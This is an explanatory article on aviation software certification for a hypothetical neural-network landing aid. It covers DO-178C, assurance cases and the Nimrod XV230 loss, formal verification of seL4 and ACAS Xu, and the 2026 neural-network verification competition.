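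Pilots also deserve some of the credit for the safety record. The National Research Council describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005, whose pilot received warnings that it was both flying too fast and close to stalling. An accelerometer had failed, and after a restart the software did not check again whether the accelerometer was working. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, but the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet before he regained control and landed safely. Daniels takes this as a sign that aviation may have relied less on automation than people supposed. A pilot would have much less time to recover from a fault in a landing aid that steers close to the ground.

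Critics' main objection is that nobody has measured the link between objectives and failure rates. The tolerable rate is a hundred times lower for a catastrophic condition than for a hazardous one, yet level A adds only two objectives to level B and requires more independence. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate at any level, or on the value of any single objective. He cites one comparison, in which Andy German analysed software from the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft with tools that examine code without running it. German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between levels A and B. This evidence is weak, because it comes from one aircraft and many anomalies are harmless, but it does not support a hundredfold improvement.

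Rushby offers a way to connect correctness with failure rates. He calls software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and require enough testing to show that its chance of failing is below about one in 1,000. Aircraft certifiers assume that imperfect software will fail, so the development process has to make imperfection very unlikely. If level A software really fails less than once in a billion hours, its chance of being imperfect must be about one in a billion.

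Rushby doubts this. Several recent systems had caused incidents after far fewer than a billion hours, which suggests an overall failure rate of about one in 10 million hours, or worse. He supposes that extensive testing of complete aircraft already keeps the second factor below one in 1,000, although developers take no credit for that testing. The process would then only have to keep the chance of imperfection to about one in 10,000. Rushby admits that his sketch is simplified and ignores, for example, the difference between failures per hour and failures per use. Still, it attributes a believable share of the software's reliability to the process and a large share to testing.

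Defenders can reply that correctness is the right aim for DO-178C because other standards deal with safety. Holloway and Graydon agree that this argument is sound if the requirements are adequate, and note that some critics seem unaware of it. But they found no stated reason why many of the objectives should be sufficient. The committee that wrote DO-178C largely agreed on which objectives were needed but not on why, and agreed even less on why they were assigned to particular levels.

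This makes the standard hard to change safely. Daniels warns that a company trying to save money could unknowingly drop an objective that matters. He proposes an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to level D and another would verify the same program to level C, then B, then A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show what each level adds.

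Rushby also lists causes of the good record that lie outside the standard. Authorities investigate accidents thoroughly, new airliners resemble old ones, and a few experienced companies with strong safety cultures have done most of the development work. He worries that outsourcing is eroding that experience. A new company could satisfy all 71 objectives without any of these advantages. The record is therefore good evidence that the whole aviation system works for conventional software, much weaker evidence that DO-178 alone does, and almost no evidence that the same process would work for a neural network.

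### Who checks the evidence

Checking every objective takes a lot of labour. European authorities charge developers for this work. The FAA does not, and delegates much of it to engineers it approves, who usually work for the manufacturers. Rushby recognises the obvious conflict of interest, but notes that these engineers may know a system better than an outsider could and that using them greatly increases the number of reviewers.

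According to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 already let the agency delegate, and in the 1960s it allowed approved repair stations to certify modifications to aircraft. The 2005 rule created the ODA programme, which authorises whole organisations to act for the FAA.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened this system with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* lists several changes that followed. In October 2021 the agency told its oversight teams for Boeing, Pratt & Whitney and General Electric to assign FAA staff with suitable expertise within 60 days. Since September 2022, companies in the programme have had to investigate every allegation that managers interfered with employees doing FAA work, and report the results. Those employees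 may speak to FAA officials at any time. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* records that the Act also led to an expert review of Boeing's safety management and culture, published in February 2024.

The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing. It had restricted the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue them in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued them in the others (FAA, 2025). AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found Boeing's results comparable to the FAA's, and Boeing regained full authority to issue the certificates on July 20, 2026. The programme has also grown, and companies can now take on some certification of pilots and other aviation personnel (NBAA, 2025).

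An airworthiness certificate covers one newly built aircraft. Boeing's restored authority to issue these certificates lets it confirm that each aircraft, including its software, matches a design the FAA has already approved. According to Airways, this authority does not extend to certifying the 737 MAX or 787 designs again. Approving a new design such as the landing aid requires a different judgement, and a delegated engineer would have no DO-178C objective for deciding whether the aid's neural network was trained well enough.

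## Assurance cases and the argument for explicit evidence

DO-178C lists the evidence that a software developer must produce but does not explain why that evidence should be enough. An assurance case explains this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. Because the developer chooses the argument, a case can cover a part that fits no existing standard, such as the landing aid's neural network. The National Research Council's 2007 report, *Software for Dependable Systems*, argued that nobody should regard software as dependable without an assurance case.

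### The 2007 report

The FAA, the National Security Agency, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research sponsored the National Research Council study. They were worried about the spread of software into critical roles and unsure whether certification was worth its high cost. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, chaired the committee of 13, which worked for two years. Its members included John Rushby and engineers from Google and Microsoft.

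The National Research Council committee found little data on software failures and little evidence about which development methods worked or whether certification helped. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson contrasts this with road safety, where a US agency recorded every fatal crash, about 40,000 a year at the time, and researchers could use the records to link a vehicle's design to its risks. No agency kept such records for deaths caused by software. The committee therefore declined to endorse any particular method. It called claims of extraordinary dependability based on following a process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It also suspected that much of the benefit of DO-178B came from the careful culture it encouraged.

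If the way a developer works does not show that the product is safe, someone has to show it directly. The committee put this burden of proof on the developer and set three requirements:

- **Explicit claims.** The developer states which properties the system has, what it assumes about the surroundings, and how dependable each property is, preferably as a number.
- **Evidence.** The developer argues that the properties follow from the system's design and the stated assumptions. Testing alone will rarely be enough, so the argument also needs analysis of the design and code.
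- **Expertise.** The developer may use any method, but needs enough skill to choose well and must justify departures from best practice.

Claims should concern the physical world and not just the software's inputs and outputs. Jackson illustrates this with the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. Its designers wanted to prevent reverse thrust in flight, but they wrote the requirement in terms of signals from turning wheels. The aircraft skimmed over water on the runway, its wheels did not turn, and the software disabled reverse thrust as specified. A claim about being on the ground might have led someone to question whether turning wheels were a reliable sign of it. For the landing aid, the claim should concern the aircraft's position over the real runway. A claim about how accurately the software locates the runway's corners in the image would not account for a camera that had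 shifted in its mounting.

The committee expected strong evidence to be affordable only for small components. It advised developers to design systems so that one or a few simple parts guarantee each critical property, whatever the rest of the system does. As a rule of thumb, it proposed that reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it.

On this basis, the National Research Council recommended that certifiers inspect the claims and evidence, and treat a rigorous process as necessary but not sufficient. It also wanted developers to disclose their claims and evidence to customers, include security in the assurance case, and make clear who is legally and professionally accountable for failures. It considered no software dependable if its maker disclaimed responsibility for failures to meet the claims. It recommended that software experts take part in accident investigations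 and that failure reports include the software itself where possible. It deliberately did not address these recommendations to particular agencies.

### What regulators and industry adopted

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces assurance cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. By the time Jackson wrote, the UK Ministry of Defence was already asking contractors for a software reliability case, even at the bidding stage. In a 2008 briefing on the National Research Council study, Rushby said such cases were gaining favour in UK air traffic management and UK defence, and at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

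Adoption has grown since the 2007 report, though it is hard to say how much the report contributed. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, recommends that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that the car industry's standard ISO 26262 and the railway standard EN 50129 both require a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in one particular graphical notation by 2014. The paper applies that notation to the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, with the top-level claim that such a system does not lead to catastrophic impact.

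Civil aviation changed less, and DO-178C kept its list of objectives. The call for better data also seems to have had little effect. Graydon and Holloway later wrote in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little was known about whether standards for safety-critical software work.

### A case for the landing aid

Most modern assurance cases use a structure that researchers at the University of York and the London company Adelard developed in the 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. The structure is a tree with the main claim at the top, subclaims below it that together should establish it, and the evidence at the bottom. York's version, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and Adelard's, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, both draw the tree as a diagram.

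In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) add sideclaims to assurance arguments. Each step in an argument can have a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. They also introduce evidence in two stages, first as a claim about what someone measured and then as a claim about what the measurement means. For example, "the tests reached the required coverage" is a claim about a measurement, and "the program contains no unreachable code" is a conclusion drawn from it. That conclusion depends on the sideclaim that the testers measured coverage on the program that will run.

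The landing aid's top claim could be that, inside its operational design domain, it gives wrong guidance without a warning on no more than one landing in a billion. A small case might support this with five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The aid steers only inside its domain | Tests of the position check; a procedure for pilots to check the weather | The satellite position is correct and pilots follow the procedure |
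| 2. The network is wrong on no more than one landing in 100,000 | 300,000 faultless landings with the aid running in the background | Those landings represent the ones it will meet in service |
| 3. A monitor misses no more than one in 10,000 of the network's errors | 30,000 deliberately provoked errors, all caught | Provoked errors resemble real ones |
| 4. The crew receives every warning the monitor raises | Warning software developed to DO-178C level A | The requirements for the warning are complete |
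| 5. The installed network is the one that the developer tested | A comparison of the installed file with the approved one | The camera and its mounting are also unchanged |

A reviewer could object even to this small case, because subclaims 2 and 3 together use up the whole allowance of one in a billion and leave none of it for the chance that the warning fails to sound.

The weakest link is the sideclaim to subclaim 3. The 300,000 background landings contained no errors, so the developer has no real error to compare with the 30,000 provoked ones. The better the network performs in testing, the less anyone learns about how it fails. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that real errors differ from provoked ones, and that the monitor would then miss one in ten of them. The expected rate of uncorrected errors becomes

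10⁻⁵ × (0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸,

which is 11 times the target. More background landings would help mainly by producing some genuine errors to study.

Jackson says a case should be auditable, complete and sound. A complete case leaves no gaps for a certifier to fill with intuition, and it marks every unproved assumption so that someone can take responsibility for it. In this example, the airline would have to train pilots to check the weather, and its mechanics would have to report any change to the camera.

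### Where cases go wrong

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and to interpret doubtful results in its favor. Hobbs writes that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues cite a stronger criticism by Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, who suggested that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored.

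The bias can get worse if the developer writes the case after fixing the design, because a serious flaw is then expensive to correct and the author is under pressure to explain it away. The National Research Council thought that writing a case afterwards was possible in theory but would cost too much in practice. Jackson adds that the developer loses the chance to choose a design whose safety is easier to demonstrate. Habli and colleagues reply that some critics wrongly assume every case comes at the end of development. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), for instance, starts its safety cases while a project is still a concept.

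Reviewers may also be unable to check what they receive. The Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* reports that safety cases for offshore installations are 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

All these problems contributed to a British military accident. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft numbered XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes, and the government published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

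The fire probably started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe, in a bay that had no fire suppression system. Design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had together created the danger. The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to find it after regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, cost more than £400,000.

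The executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations failed in turn:

1. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, listed as H73, was in both groups. At the handover meetings, the company deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.
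2. The ministry's Nimrod team did not read the reports carefully. It later graded the remaining hazards itself and marked H73 as "tolerable".
3. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

A widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years underlay these failures. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to engineers, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the case and very few people there knew it existed. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

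Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The evidence partly supports him, because the existing safety case already listed the fatal hazard and somebody only had to follow it up. But an investigation of one failure cannot show how often safety cases prevent accidents, because prevented accidents are not investigated.

He called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he did not recommend abolishing them. He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to rename them "risk cases". He meant the new name to remind authors that no system is absolutely safe and that they should argue only that its risks are under control. He was also wary of GSN, having seen diagrams several yards long whose complexity gave false comfort.

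The ministry kept the safety case and its old name. Its manual for military aircraft, the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, now includes lessons from the mistakes made with the Nimrod, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation lists those mistakes in its guide for inspectors. Before the Nimrod review, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that outside consultants wrote safety cases to satisfy regulators and that auditors checked only the paperwork. After the review, the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* asked that a safety case serve the people who run a plant and not be a "paper exercise" for approval. Similar complaints in three industries suggest that the incentive to produce reassuring documents is stronger than the guidance against it.

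### Recording the doubts

One response to confirmation bias is to make searching for objections part of building the case. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not hold. Robin Bloomfield (Adelard and City, University of London) and Rushby made defeaters central to the method they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers record each defeater in the case and how they dealt with it, much as safety engineers do in a hazard log. They may also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false.

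For the landing aid, a defeater to subclaim 3 might be that the monitor's satellite receiver fails near a source of radio interference. The developer could answer it by running flight tests near such a source or by changing the design so that the aid stops steering when the signal is doubtful. Otherwise the doubt would remain in the case, and the developer would have to show that its risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby call a finished argument indefeasible when no credible new information would change its conclusion.

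The method also tests whether evidence distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one. One measure they use is

log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C the claim. Suppose that a network meeting its target would pass a certain set of tests 95 percent of the time, but an inadequate one would pass 90 percent of the time. The ratio is only 1.06, so a pass provides almost no support, however impressive it looks. If the inadequate network would pass only 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 19. An author who thinks only about whether a result is consistent with safety would treat the two passes alike.

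These rules might have helped with the Nimrod, because an open hazard such as H73 would have kept the case visibly unfinished. But the ministry's team closed H73 by calling it tolerable, and people can dismiss a defeater in the same way. Practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) also had no clear criterion for when to stop looking for defeaters, and did not know whether to keep resolved ones in the argument. One of them thought the best way to gain confidence was an open discussion between the case's authors and several reviewers.

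### Putting a number on confidence

It is natural to ask how confident a reviewer should be in the top claim as a whole. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in each subclaim, on the assumption that the subclaims are independent. If a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the landing aid's five subclaims, the result is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent.

Without that assumption, the five doubts of 5 percent each add up to 25 percent, which gives a lower limit of 75 percent. These figures fall as a case grows, even when the developer adds subclaims to make the argument more thorough. With 50 subclaims at 95 percent, multiplication gives 8 percent.

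In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Their new method takes account of why a step has several subclaims. Some cover different circumstances, while others check the same thing in different ways and may leave less doubt together than any would alone. If testing and code analysis each have a 5 percent chance of missing a fault, independently of each other, the chance that both miss it is 0.25 percent.

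Bloomfield and Rushby calculate these figures only after checking the logic and looking for defeaters. They acknowledge that numbers can mislead, and cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers doubted that the rubber seals would work in the cold. The figures are more useful for comparing parts of a case than for measuring safety. Based on the figures for the landing aid, the developer would next spend money on subclaim 3.

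### Templates and independent assessors

A developer can miss an important subject altogether, and a template reduces this risk. Researchers at York published one for machine learning in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It takes safety requirements from the analysis of the whole system and covers six stages, each with a ready-made pattern of argument:

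1. Define what the machine-learning component does and which safety requirements apply to it.
2. Turn these into measurable requirements, such as a maximum error in the runway's position and the range of light in which it must hold.
3. Show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Verify the model with data that the developers did not use to build it.
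6. Show that it still meets its requirements once installed in the complete system.

AMLAS would require the landing aid's developer to defend the sideclaim to subclaim 2, because stage 3 calls for a justification that the data represent real landings. AMLAS does not specify how many images of wet runways are enough.

UL 4600, which the US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers complete autonomous products, mainly driverless road vehicles. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and other topics that the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for performance on the road. Developers must also track measurements in service that would show when a claim is no longer true, which addresses Haddon-Cave's complaint that finished cases sat untouched on shelves. The landing aid's developer could track how often the monitor rejects the network's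 output at each airport, since a sudden rise at one airport might mean that the runway had been repainted.

UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, as the National Research Council did in 2007. The council cited the licensed engineers who inspect aircraft and the authorised bodies that inspect European railways. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that separation from the manufacturer is not enough. An assessor also needs the time and skill to read the assurance case, and the authority to reject it.

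### Do assurance cases improve safety?

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at York, describe the evidence for the value of such cases as poor. The main review they found relied on published literature, little of it systematic, and on interviews in which practitioners judged their own work. Accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". They list the lack of control studies, secrecy about real cases and the cost of the work among the obstacles to better research. They note that most other safety activities have not been shown to be worthwhile either, so the fair question is whether a safety case is a better use of money than alternatives such as detailed standards for each kind of product.

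Smaller studies suggest that assurance cases help people communicate. Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) said that cases helped specialists from different fields discuss safety, but they complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced staff. *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* describes a field trial in which everyone involved in a computer service used GSN to argue for or against its dependability. The service still failed during the trial, but the written arguments made problems easier to find and to share between organisations. Neither study measured whether assurance cases help reviewers judge safety more accurately.

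Such an experiment seems feasible. Researchers could plant known flaws in the design of a landing aid, give one group of reviewers an assurance case and another the same evidence without the argument, and count the flaws each group finds. A third group could receive a case with recorded defeaters, to test whether the defeaters reduce confirmation bias.

### Writing and checking cases with language models

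Large language models could reduce the labour of writing and reviewing long cases. Much of the work so far uses them to criticise arguments. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) asked models for defeaters to the assurance cases of two systems. The models found defeaters that experts had already identified and plausible new ones. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) also used AI to generate defeaters.

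*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested several models as reviewers of assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 performed best and could be useful assistants. The models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to help a developer, and the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

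Using a model to look for defeaters seems safer than letting it write the argument, because a false objection takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a false reassurance can hide a hazard. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) suggests that the effort of building a case may be what makes it good, because people have to think the problem through. He also asks why he once preferred the "worse" of the safety reports he had read. A model that writes fluently could make that mistake more common, and could give a team like the Nimrod's a polished document without anyone having thought about the hot pipe.

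## Mathematical proof of software and neural networks

A formal proof covers every case of a program's behavior, whereas tests cover only a sample. The developer describes the program mathematically, states a property it should have, and derives that property by logic. For the landing aid, such a proof could support the subclaim that the crew receives every warning the monitor raises.

A mathematical proof shows that, if its assumptions hold, a model of the program has a particular property for every input. The result doesn't include a failure rate, so it doesn't need billions of hours of testing to support it. It can still mislead if the model differs from the program that runs, if an assumption is false in service, or if safety depends on a property the proof doesn't cover.

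Proof can catch errors that testing misses. One incorrect version of the warning software's decision passed all four MC/DC tests and gave the wrong result only when all three of its conditions were true. A proof has to cover every combination of conditions, so an attempt to prove this version correct would fail.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking is automatic. An engineer supplies a finite model of the system and a property, and a program called a model checker tests the property by examining every state the model can reach. For the warning software, the state might record whether the aid is steering, whether the camera works, how many images in a row have shown no runway (0 to 5), and whether the warning is on. That makes 2 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 48 states. If the property fails, the checker returns the sequence of events that led to the failure, which helps the engineer fix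 the fault. Model checking is limited by the number of states, which multiplies with every variable. One additional 32-bit number can multiply it by about four billion. Checkers can treat many states as a group, but large programs still have too many for them to handle.

In theorem proving, someone writes a mathematical argument and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. The argument can cover infinitely many states. For example, an engineer could show that the count of missed images is right at the start, and that if it is right after one image, it is right after the next. This proves the count correct for a flight of any length. If the engineer writes the limit as N instead of five, the result holds for every limit. The drawback has been that finding the argument took a lot of work, usually by experts.

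### The cost of proving seL4

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-known example of theorem proving on this scale. A kernel is the core program that controls access to memory and the processor, so a fault in it can defeat safeguards in all the software running on it. The seL4 team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed executable version, and the C code. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that each level does only what the level above allows.

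Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. The proofs run to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The original verification took about 20 person-years, a rate of fewer than two lines of C per person per working day. At that rate, a million lines of flight software would take about 2,300 person-years. This explains why the National Research Council expected strong evidence to be affordable only for small components.

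*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes later proofs that the kernel also protects the confidentiality and integrity of data. In *seL4*, Heiser calls the kernel "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)". The original proof assumed, for instance, that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. The seL4 developers also acknowledge that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

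### How aviation gives credit for proofs

Aviation has had a standard for using proofs as certification evidence since December 2011, when RTCA published DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. It covers model checking, theorem proving and abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on the values a program's variables can take. Under DO-333, a method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must justify every assumption and, if a tool's output replaces other checks, show that the tool is fit for that use.

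A proof can then replace reviews and many tests. MC/DC applies only to tests, so a developer who relies on proofs must instead show, among other things, that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended code. Some tests on the real computer are still required, because a proof about source code cannot reveal a fault in the processor.

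Airbus engineers used this approach before DO-333. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes how proofs replaced some tests of individual program units. DO-333 permits proofs but does not require them. The organisers of a certification panel at the seL4 summit (2026) wrote that certification frameworks still resisted any meaningful requirement for formal verification.

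### Proving a property of a neural network

Proofs about neural networks have a simple general form. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the claim is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

A verifier tries either to prove this claim or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y. The quickest method carries intervals through the network, working out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two identical neurons:

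h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2).

Its output is h1 − h2. Let x1 lie in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The smallest value of x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
2. Both neurons therefore lie in [0.3, 0.7].
3. The output lies between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The true output is always 0, because the two neurons are identical. The interval [−0.4, 0.4] is correct but loose, because the method records each neuron's range separately and ignores that the two move together. These bounds prove that the output stays within 0.5 of zero, but they can't determine whether it stays within 0.1, even though it does.

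### Closing the gap

A neuron of this kind either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once an exact solver has fixed which of these happens at every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods give an exact answer. In the example, x1 − x2 is never below 0.3, so both neurons always pass their input on and the solver finds the answer 0 at once. Neurons that could do either can make the solver take much longer, because n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

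No known method avoids this growth for every network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes test problems that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed, which encode logic puzzles as networks. An input that breaks the stated property exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such puzzles, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

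Branch-and-bound reduces the work by splitting the problem only where necessary. The tool calculates bounds that are quick to compute, stops if they are good enough, and otherwise divides the problem and repeats the process on each part. It can divide the problem by splitting the ranges of the inputs. In the example, cutting both ranges into 40 parts gives 1,600 boxes and narrows the bounds to [−0.01, 0.01]. The same division would produce 102 million boxes with five inputs, and it would be infeasible with the thousands of inputs in a picture.

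For larger networks, tools usually split on whether neurons are on or off and use bounds that track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose that x1 and x2 both lie in [0.4, 0.6], so that z = x1 − x2 lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and either neuron could be on or off. Plain intervals put the output within 0.2 of zero. A tool can instead enclose each neuron between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.1, which puts the output within 0.1 of zero. A single split on the sign of z then finishes the proof, because both neurons equal z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output is 0 in either case.

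Real problems can need far more splits. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* lists 142 million subproblems for one leading tool and 5 million for a newer method on the same 40 properties.

### The proofs about ACAS X and ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X, which its developers also tested statistically, was an early subject for proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used equations of motion for two aircraft. They assumed that one flew straight and that the pilot of the other followed each ACAS X instruction with at least a stated acceleration. With a theorem prover, they established the positions from which a given instruction would prevent a near mid-air collision. They compared these positions with the instructions ACAS X gave and found cases in which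 its advice conflicted with the theorem. The proof gave the developers a precise standard for checking ACAS X, but did not itself make the system safe.

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns. Its decisions came from a table of about 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes. Each of the 45 networks had 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice as outputs.

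In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used an exact solver to check ten properties of these networks. One property required that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder was 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching. The solver proved many of the properties and found counterexamples to others. The checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) is a software tutorial on running these checks.

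Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether an aircraft that followed the networks' advice from moment to moment would avoid a collision. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight, and still found that the early prototype allowed collisions. A network can therefore satisfy many proved properties and still fail at its main task if nobody has tried to prove that it performs that task.

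### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on computers of similar cost, with a time limit for each problem. In the 2026 main track, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report, 13 tools faced 3,373 problems. The table shows the four best and a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple:

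| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total decided | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

The winner decided 94 percent of the problems, but this overstates what the tools can do for a camera system. Almost a third of the problems concern small networks that classify sentences and have about 4,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems involve it.

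Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. This matters for certification because DO-333 requires a sound method, and a tool can contain bugs even if its mathematics is sound. The organisers hope eventually to make tools produce proofs that a separate program can check. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a property on one computer but not on another. A proof about a landing network would therefore have to allow for the arithmetic of the onboard processor.

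### Why nobody can state the runway property

The landing aid must satisfy a property such as "for every picture of a runway taken from inside the landing cone, the network places the corners within two pixels of their true positions". The acceptable outputs are easy to define, but the inputs are hard to define because a picture reaches the network as a list of numbers, and nobody has a formula for which lists show a runway. *Science of Safe AI* calls such properties semantic and notes that formal verification often cannot handle them.

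Researchers therefore usually start with a known picture and prove that small changes to it do not cause errors. One set of problems in VNN-COMP uses an object detector with 52-by-52-pixel pictures. The property to check is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any change of limited size. Kouvaros and colleagues, whose work Bougacha and colleagues cite, proved results of this kind for networks that find key points on a runway.

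Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but a person would see no difference between them. A colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are about 10³⁸⁷⁰ possible pictures. The proof does not cover a cloud shadow that darkens half the runway by 20 steps. The *Science of Safe AI* participants make the same criticism, noting that real disturbances come from rain, fog and changes to the scene.

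Another approach is to move the camera instead of changing pixels freely. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this with three-dimensional scans of rooms, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre either way. At that step size, the landing aid's 5.4-kilometre range of distances would need 270 million separate proofs, before allowing for changes in height or heading. Larger steps might work because a distant runway changes slowly in the picture, but each proof would still apply to only one runway in one kind of light.

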